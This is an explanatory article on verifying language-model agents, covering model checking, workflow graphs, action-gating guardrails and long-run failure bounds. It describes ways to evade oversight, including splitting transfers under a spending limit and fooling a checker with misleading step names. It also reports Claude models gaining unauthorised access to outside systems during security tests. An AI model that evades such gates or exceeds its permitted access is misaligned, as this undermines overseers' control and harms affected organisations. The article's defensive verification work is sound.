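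In *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) proved that networks with changing weights can compute things that no Turing machine can. The extra power comes from allowing patterns of change that no program could generate. An agent that updates its weights with ordinary training code doesn't have this power, because a Turing machine can simulate both the network and the code.

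### The objection that every computer is finite

Real hardware has finite memory, so every real agent has finitely many states. If its environment is also finite, an exhaustive search would settle any question about the two together. On this view, undecidability applies only to idealised machines.

The logic is correct, but on standard hardware with 64-bit numbers, Siegelmann and Sontag's counter is exact only up to 53. The next addition rounds q to 1, and after that, subtracting one from the count leaves q at 1. Cui and colleagues make a related criticism of many universality proofs for transformers. A proof that lets the context window or numerical precision grow with the input describes a family of ever larger models, whereas a company deploys a single model with fixed limits.

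But decidability in principle doesn't provide a usable procedure. A context of 200,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000^200,000, or 10^1,000,000, possible contents. That is too many to check one by one, given that the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A smarter search doesn't always help, because an agent that can run any program that fits in its context window can run one that counts to an astronomically large number before misbehaving. A bounded check would have to cover that many steps to find the violation.

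A proof can still be possible when a system has a huge number of states. Sheeran and colleagues verified a counter with 2^1000 possible states in 44 seconds, because a short argument covered all of them. Engineers have three main ways to make a short argument possible for agents with large memories.

People verifying an agent can choose a property that doesn't depend on most of its memory. If ordinary software checks every deletion against its own list of approvals, "no unapproved deletion" depends on that list and the checking code. The verifier can then allow for any content in the agent's context. This over-approximation was too coarse for the original file-cleaning agent, which decided for itself whether to delete, but when separate software decides, nothing in the context can cause a violation.

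Restricting the format of an agent's memory can make it possible to prove properties that hold however long the agent runs. Schuurmans's system is an example, although it was built to show computational power. Its memory can grow without limit, but each prompt contains only the instructions for one of 15 states and one tape symbol, which has two possible values. One state ignores the symbol, so there are 29 distinct prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, and each answer was correct. It follows by induction that the system imitates the Turing machine correctly at every step, provided the model keeps giving the same answers to the same prompts. The proof doesn't establish whether the simulated program ever stops, which remains undecidable in general.

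An assistant's memory could also be restricted enough to test every prompt the model might receive. Suppose that at each step the model sees only a form with ten yes/no fields and one of 50 standard requests. There are then 1,024 × 50 = 51,200 possible prompts, few enough to test them all. Adding a free-text field would make this impractical, because the number of possible prompts would grow exponentially with the length of the field.

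Where free text is unavoidable, engineers can use abstraction, which groups many memories into a few classes. For version B of the file-cleaning agent, which pins the rule, two classes were enough: contexts with the rule and contexts without it. For a language model, engineers would also have to show that the model obeys the rule in every context in the first class. If the rule takes up 20 tokens at a fixed position, the other 199,980 can be anything, so the class contains 10^999,900 contexts. Abstraction removes the difficulty of reasoning about many steps, but the remaining claim about a single step covers too many contexts to check one by one.

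## Model checking an agent that contains a language model

Nobody can write down a transition relation for everything a language model might do with the text it reads. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) points out that model checking gives strong guarantees for systems with explicit models, which language-model agents lack. Researchers have tried two workarounds. Some run the real model on every prompt that can arise in a small task and record its answers. Others assume that the model may answer anything and check the workflow around it.

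### Asking the model in every state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, ran real models. They describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state after each action. The engineer also supplies an encoder I, which turns a state into a prompt, and a parser O, which turns the model's reply into an action. If f is the language model, the agent's action in state s is

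π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

In one of their tasks, Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with cells numbered 0 to 15. It starts in cell 0 and tries to reach a frisbee in cell 15 without falling into the holes at 5, 7, 11 and 12. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the direction it chose only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other. The tool builds its model as follows:

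1. It encodes cell 0 as a prompt that gives the rules, the positions of the holes and the current cell, and asks for the name of one action.
2. It sends the prompt to the language model and parses the reply, for example RIGHT.
3. It adds only the cells that this action can lead to. From cell 0, RIGHT leads to cell 1, slides down to cell 4, or slides up against the border and stays at 0.
4. It repeats the first three steps for each new cell until no new cells appear.

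Every state now has a single action, so the model is a Markov chain, in which only chance decides what happens next. The tool passes this chain to Storm, the probabilistic model checker presented in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026). Let p(s) be the probability of ever falling into a hole from state s. It is 1 in a hole and 0 in any state that cannot lead to one. In every other state it is the average of p over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. In cell 6, which has a hole on each side, an agent that answers DOWN falls in with probability 2/3 and otherwise reaches cell 10, so p(6) = 2/3 + p(10)/3. Storm solves these equations together, and the result covers runs of any length.

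Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on Frozen Lake and two other tasks. In Taxi, the agent must not run out of fuel, and in Stock Market, a trader must not go bankrupt. For comparison, they also checked a small network trained on each task by reinforcement learning. These are the probabilities of failure:

| Model | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
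| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is less impressive than it looks, because the agent never reaches the frisbee. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, and the only way to stay within four cells with no risk of a hole is to answer UP everywhere in the top row, which makes the agent slide back and forth along the border forever. The trained network falls into a hole 18% of the time because it tries to cross. That is about as well as any agent can do at crossing, since Gross later calculated that no strategy reaches the frisbee with a probability above 0.822.

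These models are far weaker than current ones, so the table is mainly evidence that the method works. The method is slow even on tasks this small, because a language model takes much longer to answer than a small network. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state.

### What the probabilities assume

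The environment has to be finite, with known probabilities. A grid of ice meets both conditions, but an inbox doesn't, because nobody can list the possible emails or say how likely each one is.

The results also apply to the encoder, model and parser together. In Taxi, the parser couldn't turn two of DeepSeek-R1's replies into valid actions, so the tool used a default action. DeepSeek-R1's chain had only six states, so the default may have contributed to its perfect score. Changing the prompt's wording changes f(I(s)), so it requires a new check.

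Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. A deployed model usually samples its replies, and may answer LEFT on one visit to a cell and DOWN on the next. A memoryless agent that samples would still give a Markov chain if the tool had the probability of each reply, but the software Gross and colleagues used to run the models didn't provide these probabilities. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always pick the most probable token, but Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, notes that cloud services do not guarantee identical replies even then.

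The most important condition for long-running agents is that the agent has no memory. Each prompt describes only the current state, so the model's answer in cell 6 doesn't depend on which cells the agent visited earlier. Most deployed agents instead read their accumulated history before every action. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the context as, in effect, the agent's state.

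### What a history would cost

In Frozen Lake, an agent without memory needs at most one prompt per cell. If the prompt includes the agent's whole history, it can differ for every route to the same cell. Each action has up to three outcomes, so there can be up to 3^30, or about 2 × 10^14, histories after 30 steps, and the tool would have to query the model for each one. At one query per second, 3^30 queries would take about 6.5 million years.

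Borders and holes reduce the number of routes, but not by enough. Suppose Mistral could see its history and still always answered UP. It would stay in the same four cells, but after 30 steps it could have followed any of about 2.5 × 10^12 routes. The tool could not assume that Mistral always answers UP, because the queries are meant to check that.

Shortening the agent's memory would greatly reduce the number of possible prompts. If the prompt showed only the agent's last six cells, there would be at most 16 × 5^5 = 50,000 prompts, because at each step the agent can only stay where it is or move to one of four neighbours. At one prompt per second, the tool could try them all in about 14 hours, and the result would cover runs of any length.

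*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* looks for small states of this kind because the lasting information in a history may be much smaller than its text. A verifier could use such a state only if the agent acted on it alone. If the agent also kept the full text, two histories with the same compact state could lead to different actions.

### Sampling and fixed policies

Other tools account for the language model's own randomness. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks the text that a model might generate from a given prompt. At each step, the method keeps only the k most probable tokens, then narrows them further with a threshold on cumulative probability. The result therefore applies to a restricted model and doesn't rule out a failure that begins with an excluded token, unless the deployed model has the same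 restriction.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) also accounts for the sequences it leaves out. Each state in its chain is the entire sequence of tokens so far, so the chain captures how the model's earlier output affects its later tokens. By default, the tool follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, drops sequences that become too unlikely, and stops after 20 tokens. It adds up the probability of the sequences it cuts off. If the explored sequences that have the property have total probability P, and the cut-off sequences have total probability c, the true probability of the property lies between P and P + c.

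When the property is a violation, P = 0 does not prove that the model is safe. If c is 2%, the true probability of a violation could be anything from 0 to 2%. Following more tokens narrows the range, but the number of sequences grows quickly.

The method was tested on a small GPT-2 model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. The model's vocabulary has 53 tokens, and there are only 7,840 possible parts. One version got every test case right when it always chose the most probable token, but it assigned more than 9% of its probability to other outputs, which it could produce if it sampled tokens instead. The method handles memory and sampling together, but only for one short output and without an environment that responds.

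Another approach removes the language model from the running agent. Gross asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro to write all the weights of a small neural network, which then acted as the agent. The network stays fixed and is fast to query, so Storm can check it on environments with thousands of states. In 18 runs across three tasks, every network reached the best possible probability of success. These networks still have no memory.

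Two of them also show that a proof may establish little about what happens after the checked task ends. In one task, a taxi with a small tank had to complete two jobs, and Storm proved that all six networks did so with probability 1. Gross then checked the same networks on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The original check stopped once the second job was done, so it never covered the states where these two networks fail.

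The same experiments show that counting good decisions is a poor substitute for checking whole runs. One network met the requirement that the taxi never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel before finishing both jobs. The language model then edited the weights to correct individual decisions, which raised the share of states with an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%. But the edited network met the requirement with probability 0, because its remaining errors were in states that affected the requirement. Another round of edits, using feedback from the model checker, fixed the failure.

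### Letting the model answer anything

Many agent frameworks let developers define a workflow as a graph. Its nodes are steps such as calling a language model, running a tool or asking a person for approval, and its edges show which step can follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from four common frameworks. If a language model chooses between three next steps, the tool treats all three as possible every time rather than trying to predict the choice.

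The graph over-approximates the workflow's possible runs, so if no path through the graph breaks a rule, no run of the workflow does. The model's context doesn't appear in the graph, so the proof holds for any context, however long.

Suppose an engineer builds the file-cleaning agent as a workflow in which a person approves the session and the model then repeatedly chooses between a "read" step and a "delete" step. Xavier and colleagues offer a check that removes all human steps from the graph and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. With the approval removed, the delete step is unreachable because every path begins with that approval. The workflow therefore passes, even though the agent could delete a thousand files on a single approval.

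To require a new approval each time, the engineer can add the rule "after a deletion, an approval must come before the next deletion". The tool turns this rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks whether the rule has been broken. It starts in "idle", moves to "waiting" after a deletion and returns to "idle" after an approval. A deletion during "waiting" moves it to "violated".

The tool then searches all reachable pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state. In the workflow above, it finds the path delete, model, delete, which ends in "violated". If the engineer moves the approval step to immediately before the delete step, only seven pairs are reachable (not counting the workflow's entry and exit), and none is a violation. Both checks pass, so an approval step comes before the first deletion and between any two deletions. The seven pairs form an inductive invariant,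 so the proof covers any number of passes through the loop.

The proof shows that the run went through the approval step, but not that the person said yes. It also covers only the tools that the graph names. If another step lets the model run any shell command, the model could delete files there without using the delete step. If the framework adds steps while the agent is running, the engineer has to check the new graph.

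The verification also assumes that the tool reads the graph correctly. For the LangGraph framework, the tool recognises human steps by looking for "human" in their names. A model step called "humanize_reply" could count as an approval, so a workflow with no real approval could pass.

The evidence that this works in practice is limited. Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 test workflows themselves, with 5 to 12 steps each, and deliberately included faults. The tool found structural faults in five workflows and found that ten had no human approval step. It also found one violation that ten random runs of the same workflow had missed. Checking the structure of an artificial graph with 5,000 steps took about a tenth of a second, so speed is not a problem. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often the tool reports violations on paths that a real agent would never take.

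*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentVerify also places the language model inside a finite-state machine as a component that may return anything, with separate rules for memory, tool calls, skills and human approval. The paper rates the study behind AgentVerify as having a high risk of bias, a category it uses for early work with limited testing or unmeasured claims of effectiveness.

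The assumption that the language model may answer anything works only when something other than the model enforces the rule. It is too coarse for the original file-cleaning agent, which decided for itself whether to delete.

### Plans of 5 to 30 actions

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, published from 2022 to 2026, on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. They report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies used model checking on realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that take hundreds of actions.

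Their table of costs attributes that range to a single study, *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* by Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), and it applies to plans, meaning lists of actions the agent intends to take. It is not a general limit on verification, because a proof about a workflow with a loop can cover runs of any length.

A long plan can still be easy to check. A plan of 1,000 actions with one known outcome each passes through only 1,001 states. But if each action can succeed or fail and later steps depend on the whole record of outcomes, there can be up to 2^1000 different records. VeriPlan, one of the systems in the review, avoids this growth because its plans are sequences with no branches or conditions, as *Soteria* (2026) notes. An agent that changes its plan after seeing a result needs those branches.

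The review also found no method that was sound, complete and scalable. Of the two approaches in this section, querying the real model gives an exact answer about its decisions, but only for agents with little or no memory in small environments. Treating the model as unpredictable scales well, but it can't prove that an agent is safe if its safety depends on the model's decisions. Better engineering may improve both approaches, but for agents with unlimited memory, the undecidability results rule out a sound method that always decides whether a property holds.

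Dantas and colleagues disclose weaknesses in their review. One person selected the studies. When three of the authors repeated the search as a check, they found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed and judged that three of the included papers didn't meet its criteria. The finding that no method does everything therefore applies only to those 38 studies, and a missing paper could in principle contradict it.

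### A correct proof of the wrong formula

Before a tool can check a requirement, someone has to translate it from ordinary language into a formal notation. Language models are good at writing valid formulas, but the formulas may not mean what the person intended. On one benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard planning language. Its output was valid PDDL 96.1% of the time but described the right problem only 24.8% of the time. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%.

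For linear temporal logic, which expresses conditions such as "always" and "until", the review reports correct translations in 44.4% to 86.11% of cases, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. This range comes from a 2023 study, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do considerably better. The review rates the certainty of the PDDL figures as very low, meaning that further studies would probably change them substantially.

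Later results don't settle the question, because they measure whether the verdicts are right rather than whether the translations are. Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5 translate plans and their expected behaviour into formal models, then used a model checker to decide whether the two matched. The verdicts' F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 96.3%. But a faulty translation can still lead to the right verdict on a particular plan, and the researchers leave fully correct translations to future work.

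People make the same mistakes. One of the example policies in *Agentproof*, "Deploy approval", is meant to ensure that software changes are approved before they go live. Its formula instead requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one. Under the automaton given for formulas of this type, an agent that deploys one change without any approval and never deploys again does not violate the policy.

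## Proving the software around the agent

If a proof assumes that a language model could give any answer, other software has to enforce the property being proved. That software is usually a gate, an ordinary program that checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. With a suitable gate, an engineer can leave the agent's memory out of the proof.

### A proof that leaves out the agent

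In the closed loop, a function r turns the observation and the memory into an action a, and τ(x, a) is the set of environment states that could follow. Choose a set I of environment states that contains every initial state and no bad state. In each state x, the gate does one of two things:

- If every state in τ(x, a) is in I, the gate lets the action a through.
- Otherwise, it replaces a with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, whose possible results are all in I.

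Whatever the agent proposes, the next state is in I, so I is an inductive invariant and no run ever reaches a bad state.

This argument uses neither r nor the memory h, so it applies to every possible agent, including one whose context has lost a rule and one whose weights change while it runs. Undecidability is not an obstacle because nobody has to predict what the agent will propose.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for a gate built on an SMT solver, treating the AI model as an adversary that knows all the rules. The proof has two cases. If the gate blocks an action, the state doesn't change, so it remains safe. If the gate allows the action, the solver has found it consistent with the current state and the safety rules. Consistency is enough only because every action in the paper's formal model has exactly one outcome. A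 command that could delete either of two files would pass a consistency check even if only one of the outcomes was safe. In an unpredictable environment, the gate has to rule out every unsafe outcome, so the condition above covers all of τ(x, a).

Suppose the file-cleaning agent has a gate. The user approves deletions in a separate window, and the gate records the name of each approved file. The gate allows a deletion only if the file's name has been recorded. The set I contains the states in which every missing file has a recorded approval.

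Version A still loses its rule after step 200, but the gate now blocks every unapproved deletion the agent attempts. The guarantee for version A therefore holds at every step instead of only the first 200, and the same proof covers version B.

The gate prevents unapproved deletions whatever the agent's context contains, but the context can still lead to other errors. If the agent wrongly describes a file as a duplicate and the user approves its deletion, the gate will let the agent delete it.

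### What the proof requires of the gate

Every action that could break the rule has to pass through the gate, including file deletions by scripts that don't use the delete tool. Engineers often rely on isolation to block such routes, but they can be wrong about whether a system is isolated. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected. In an earlier report on three of the incidents, Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. The company believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A proof that assumed isolation could have been valid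 and still not have applied to those runs.

The gate also needs accurate information about the environment. Suppose the user approves deleting "draft.txt", and another program then saves the finished report under that name. The gate would find the name on its list and let the agent delete the report.

At least one permitted action must always exist. Wu and colleagues' proof relies on a blocked action leaving the state unchanged, which works for a folder of files, but doing nothing in a moving car can be fatal. Suppose a car's full speed is 5 metres per step, and it can slow down by 1 metre per step each step. With a wall 8 metres ahead, a gate that looks only one step ahead would let the car continue at full speed, because it would still be 3 metres short of the wall. But the car would then cover at least 4 metres in the next step and crash whatever it did. Braking from full speed takes 4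 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres, so the set I must exclude any state in which the car is travelling at full speed with 10 metres or less ahead of it. In general, every state in I needs at least one action that is certain to keep the system in I.

Finally, the gate's code and rules have to be correct, and the agent must not be able to change them. Wu and colleagues also assume that the gate's formal description of an action matches what the action really does. Their gate accepts only actions from a small, fixed set of types, which makes this easier to check. In their tests on a money-transfer task, no attack succeeded, the gate blocked no legitimate transfer, and the core check took 0.44 milliseconds on average. They present these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as statistical evidence of security.

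### Rules that depend on the past

Many rules depend on what happened earlier. A gate can enforce them by keeping its own memory, which becomes part of the state that the proof covers. This memory can be much smaller than the agent's.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The gate can enforce this rule with one bit, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent reads a file. The gate blocks every message while the bit is 1. Any two histories that leave the bit at the same value permit the same future actions, so the gate doesn't need to store anything else about the history. A rule that requires one approval before the first deletion also needs only one bit.

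A gate that enforces a limit on total spending must keep a running total. In one type of attack in Wu and colleagues' tests, the agent splits a large transfer into several small ones, each below the limit. A gate that checks each transfer separately would allow them all. With a running total and a limit of $1,000, the gate would allow six transfers of $150 and block the seventh. The invariant "the total is at most $1,000" holds however many transfers the agent attempts.

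Other rules have no summary of fixed size. To enforce "never send the same message twice", the gate has to store every message sent, because the agent could repeat any of them. The list of approved files can also keep growing. A gate can still enforce such rules exactly, but the storage it needs grows with the run. If it runs out of space, it must either start blocking actions that the rule allows or stop guaranteeing the rule.

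### What blocking cannot enforce

Schneider showed that a mechanism that watches a single run and stops it just before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Basin et al. (2012) note that access rules based on past actions belong to this class.

A gate that blocks actions can't enforce liveness properties, because no finite run violates them. A gate for "the agent eventually reads a file" would never detect a violation, and blocking an action can't make the agent read a file anyway.

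Adding a deadline turns such a rule into a safety property, but this only partly solves the problem. Schneider's example is a rule that limits how long anyone can be made to wait for a resource. A gate that can only block actions can't make an agent release the resource when the time is up, and it can't stop time from passing. It must be able to act itself, for example by closing a file that the agent has left open. A gate with that ability can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

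The gate also cannot enforce rules that compare several possible runs. Whether an agent's messages reveal a password depends on whether a different password would have changed them, and the gate observes only the run that happened. Engineers can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading the password file". This stops the agent from leaking the password in later messages but also blocks harmless ones.

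Engineers can combine rules by placing several gates in a row. Schneider points out that this enforces all the rules at once. However, rules that work separately can together leave the agent with no permitted action. If one gate requires a log entry before every deletion and another forbids all writing to disk, the agent can't delete anything.

### Verifying an agent framework

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied the any-agent argument to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building language-model agents. They believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represented the language model as a procedure with no body, so the proof has to cover every action that the framework's interface can express.

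Their theorem connects a simple model of the safety rules with a more detailed model of the framework. It requires the following:

- The simple model obeys the rules for every possible sequence of actions.
- The two models start in corresponding states.
- Every step of the detailed model has a matching step in the simple one, with the same action and a corresponding effect.
- If a step of the simple model obeys the rules, so does the matching step of the detailed model.

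For any run of the detailed model, whichever AI chooses the actions, the matching steps form a run of the simple model with the same actions. That run obeys the rules, so the original run does too, whatever its length.

Moon and Varshney proved three rules for PocketFlow: the agent reads files only in its workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and takes no more steps than a set limit. These rules would not be enough for the file-cleaning agent. If the delete tool were on the approved list, the framework would allow every deletion, so an engineer would have to add and prove a separate rule about approvals.

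The guarantee assumes that every outside effect passes through PocketFlow's interface, which has four types of action. It doesn't cover faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend also running the framework inside a sandbox. The guarantee would be weak for an interface with a general command for running scripts, because the proof would treat very different scripts as the same kind of action. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception because judging them requires interpreting what the model's text means.

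Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two example workflows, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Normally, the model that wrote the safety rules couldn't see the framework's code, so it couldn't just describe what the code already did. For comparison, they also let it see the code.

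One proof in that comparison provided no protection. It covered a workflow that searches documents, and the template for the safety rules had no field for that workflow's main effects. The model that could see the code left the closest field empty. A statement such as "every recorded action is allowed" is automatically true of an empty record, so Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification also passed three automatic checks designed to catch poor ones.

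### Enforcing rules while the model writes

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions. In an online shop, for example, an agent may look up an order only after it has confirmed the identity of the order's owner. Agent-C enforces such a rule as follows:

1. The language model writes a tool call, such as a request for the details of an order.
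2. Agent-C looks up the facts that the rule depends on, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the call to its record of the run and uses an SMT solver to determine whether any continuation of that record would satisfy the rules.
4. If one exists, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again.

After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error without changing the shop's database. With open-weight models, it can discard only the faulty part of a call, but with closed models it has to prompt again from the beginning.

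Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules before a call, it still complies after the call. Here, "complies" means only that the record can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rules. This guarantee is enough to enforce "confirm the owner's identity before looking up an order", because a lookup without confirmation breaks the rule and nothing done later can repair it. They also prove that every run that ends normally has followed the rules.

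The result is much weaker for the rule "after opening a file, close it". Agent-C always allows the agent to open a file, because the agent could still close it later. If the agent finishes without closing the file, the run ends in an error state, so Agent-C detects the violation but doesn't prevent it. An agent that never finishes could leave the file open forever and still pass every check.

The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the data that Agent-C reads. In a real shop, customers and other agents may change the same orders at the same time. Agent-C's record also grows with every call, which is a problem for long runs. The solver reuses earlier work to reduce computation, but for many rules a bit or a counter could replace the record and use a fixed amount of memory.

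Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Agent-C, every model followed the formal rules in every task. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model followed the rules without Agent-C, and the percentage it completed within the rules without and with it:

| Model | Retail: rules followed without Agent-C | Retail: completed within the rules | Airline: rules followed without Agent-C | Airline: completed within the rules |
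|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% → 42.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 35.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 71.3% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

The theorem predicts perfect compliance, so that result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The completion rates are more informative, because blocking could easily have made the agents less useful. Instead, all four models completed more tasks within the rules. The weaker models improved most, probably because they had broken the rules so often without Agent-C. The main drawback was that tasks took longer. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without Agent-C.

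Dantas and colleagues give claims of 100% compliance their lowest certainty rating because the evidence comes from only two systems, Agent-C and AgentSpec, in narrow settings. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, AgentSpec achieved only 65% to 86% compliance on ordinary tasks. The rating is a reasonable warning against expecting the same results elsewhere, especially where the formal rules might not match the written policy. The rating doesn't weaken the theorem, which follows from its assumptions regardless of how many systems are tested.

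### When the checker is another language model

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion using the same benchmark. Its safety checker stopped up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

The study tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 episodes. Each model worked alone, with a planning step and a general checker, and with a planning step and a checker that had the benchmark's safety rules. The checker was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, so it could misjudge an action. After three consecutive rejections, the system let the last proposal through, although this happened in only 28 episodes. A gate that met the conditions above would not misjudge actions or let rejected ones through,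 so the study doesn't test the any-agent argument.

The results without a checker are essential for interpreting the low success rates:

| Model and domain | All completed tasks, model alone | Safely completed tasks, model alone | Safely completed tasks, checker with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
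| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without a checker, and adding one didn't reduce it in any of the four settings. These figures therefore don't support Dantas and colleagues' summary of the study, that enforcement reduces safe success. Rejections had little effect on completion, safe or unsafe. With a checker, the agents completed 18.7% of episodes that had a rejection but no other error, compared with 21.3% of episodes that had neither. The clearest "tax" was extra computation, since the versions with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

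Most completed tasks were unsafe because the agent had broken a rule along the way, often by using identifying details that nobody had given it. With GPT-OSS-20B, 93.7% of retail episodes contained invented data. That figure is hard to reconcile with the checker's record of stopping 94% of non-compliant actions in the same setting. One likely explanation is that the checker was instructed to approve all searches for a customer's identity, so invented details could pass at that point. Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that doesn't appear in earlier tool results. A gate could enforce this by keeping a list of the identifiers that tools have returned.

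Allowing more turns helped some agents complete more tasks, but it didn't make them safe. The main experiment allowed GPT-OSS-20B 15 turns and GLM-4-9B 30. With a limit of 15 turns, GLM-4-9B's completion rate on airline tasks without a checker would have been 17.3% instead of 28.7%. In a separate retail experiment, Sah and colleagues varied GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 10 to 80 turns. Completion rose from 3.2% at 15 turns to 5.2% at 30 and then stopped improving, while safe completion stayed near zero at every limit. The same model had completed about 21% of retail tasks in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in the simulated customers, but it is large enough that the experiment should be repeated.

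Agent-C's much better results don't seem to depend on larger models, since Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models in this study. But the two studies define violations differently, so their safe completion rates are not directly comparable.

As of August 2026, Dantas and colleagues had found no independent replication of the verifier-tax figures, and they gave the finding their lowest certainty rating. But they found two studies with a similar pattern on other benchmarks. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks while following every safety constraint. In the other, an agent designed for safety substantially narrowed the gap between acting safely and completing the task.

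## Bounds on the probability of failure over many steps

A gate can make a violation impossible only if ordinary software can recognise it. No such software exists for a rule like "never mislead the user", so an engineer can at best achieve a low probability of failure. How low it needs to be depends on how long the agent runs.

Suppose every step fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. All T steps succeed with probability (1 − p)^T, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^T:

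| Risk per step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.00000001 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

To keep the total risk of failure at 1% over a million steps, the probability of failure per step, p, has to be about 10^-8. An agent that takes one step per second reaches a million steps in less than 12 days. If p is constant and above zero, the probability of no failure in T steps, (1 − p)^T, approaches zero as T grows, so failure is certain in the long run.

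Real agents don't have a constant p. Version A of the file-cleaning agent has no risk for 200 steps, and after that its risk at each step is the chance that the user requests a deletion. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the per-step risks, each calculated on the condition that no violation has happened yet. The chance of getting through T steps is then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T).

This formula doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each factor is conditional on no failure in earlier steps. The total probability of failure is at most p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T.

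### When risk stops accumulating

To guarantee that 99% of runs never fail, however long they last, the per-step risks must add up to no more than about 0.01. Risks that fall at every step can still exceed this limit. If the risk at step t is 0.01/t², the total over an endless run is about 1.6%. If it is 0.01/t, the sum grows without limit and failure is eventually certain, although the chance of failure would take roughly 10^30 steps to reach 50%.

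Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, show what makes the risks fall in a broad class of systems. In these systems, each state is a continuous function of the previous state and a random disturbance, the safe region is bounded and includes its boundary, and the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution that covers a known, bounded range. They prove that the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains a set that no disturbance can push the system out of. Once the system is inside such a set, the set is an inductive invariant.

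If there is no such set, then from every safe state some sequence of disturbances leads to an unsafe one. Because the region is bounded and the dynamics are continuous, there is a number of steps N and a positive probability q such that the system fails within N steps with probability at least q from any safe state. The probability that the system stays safe therefore approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

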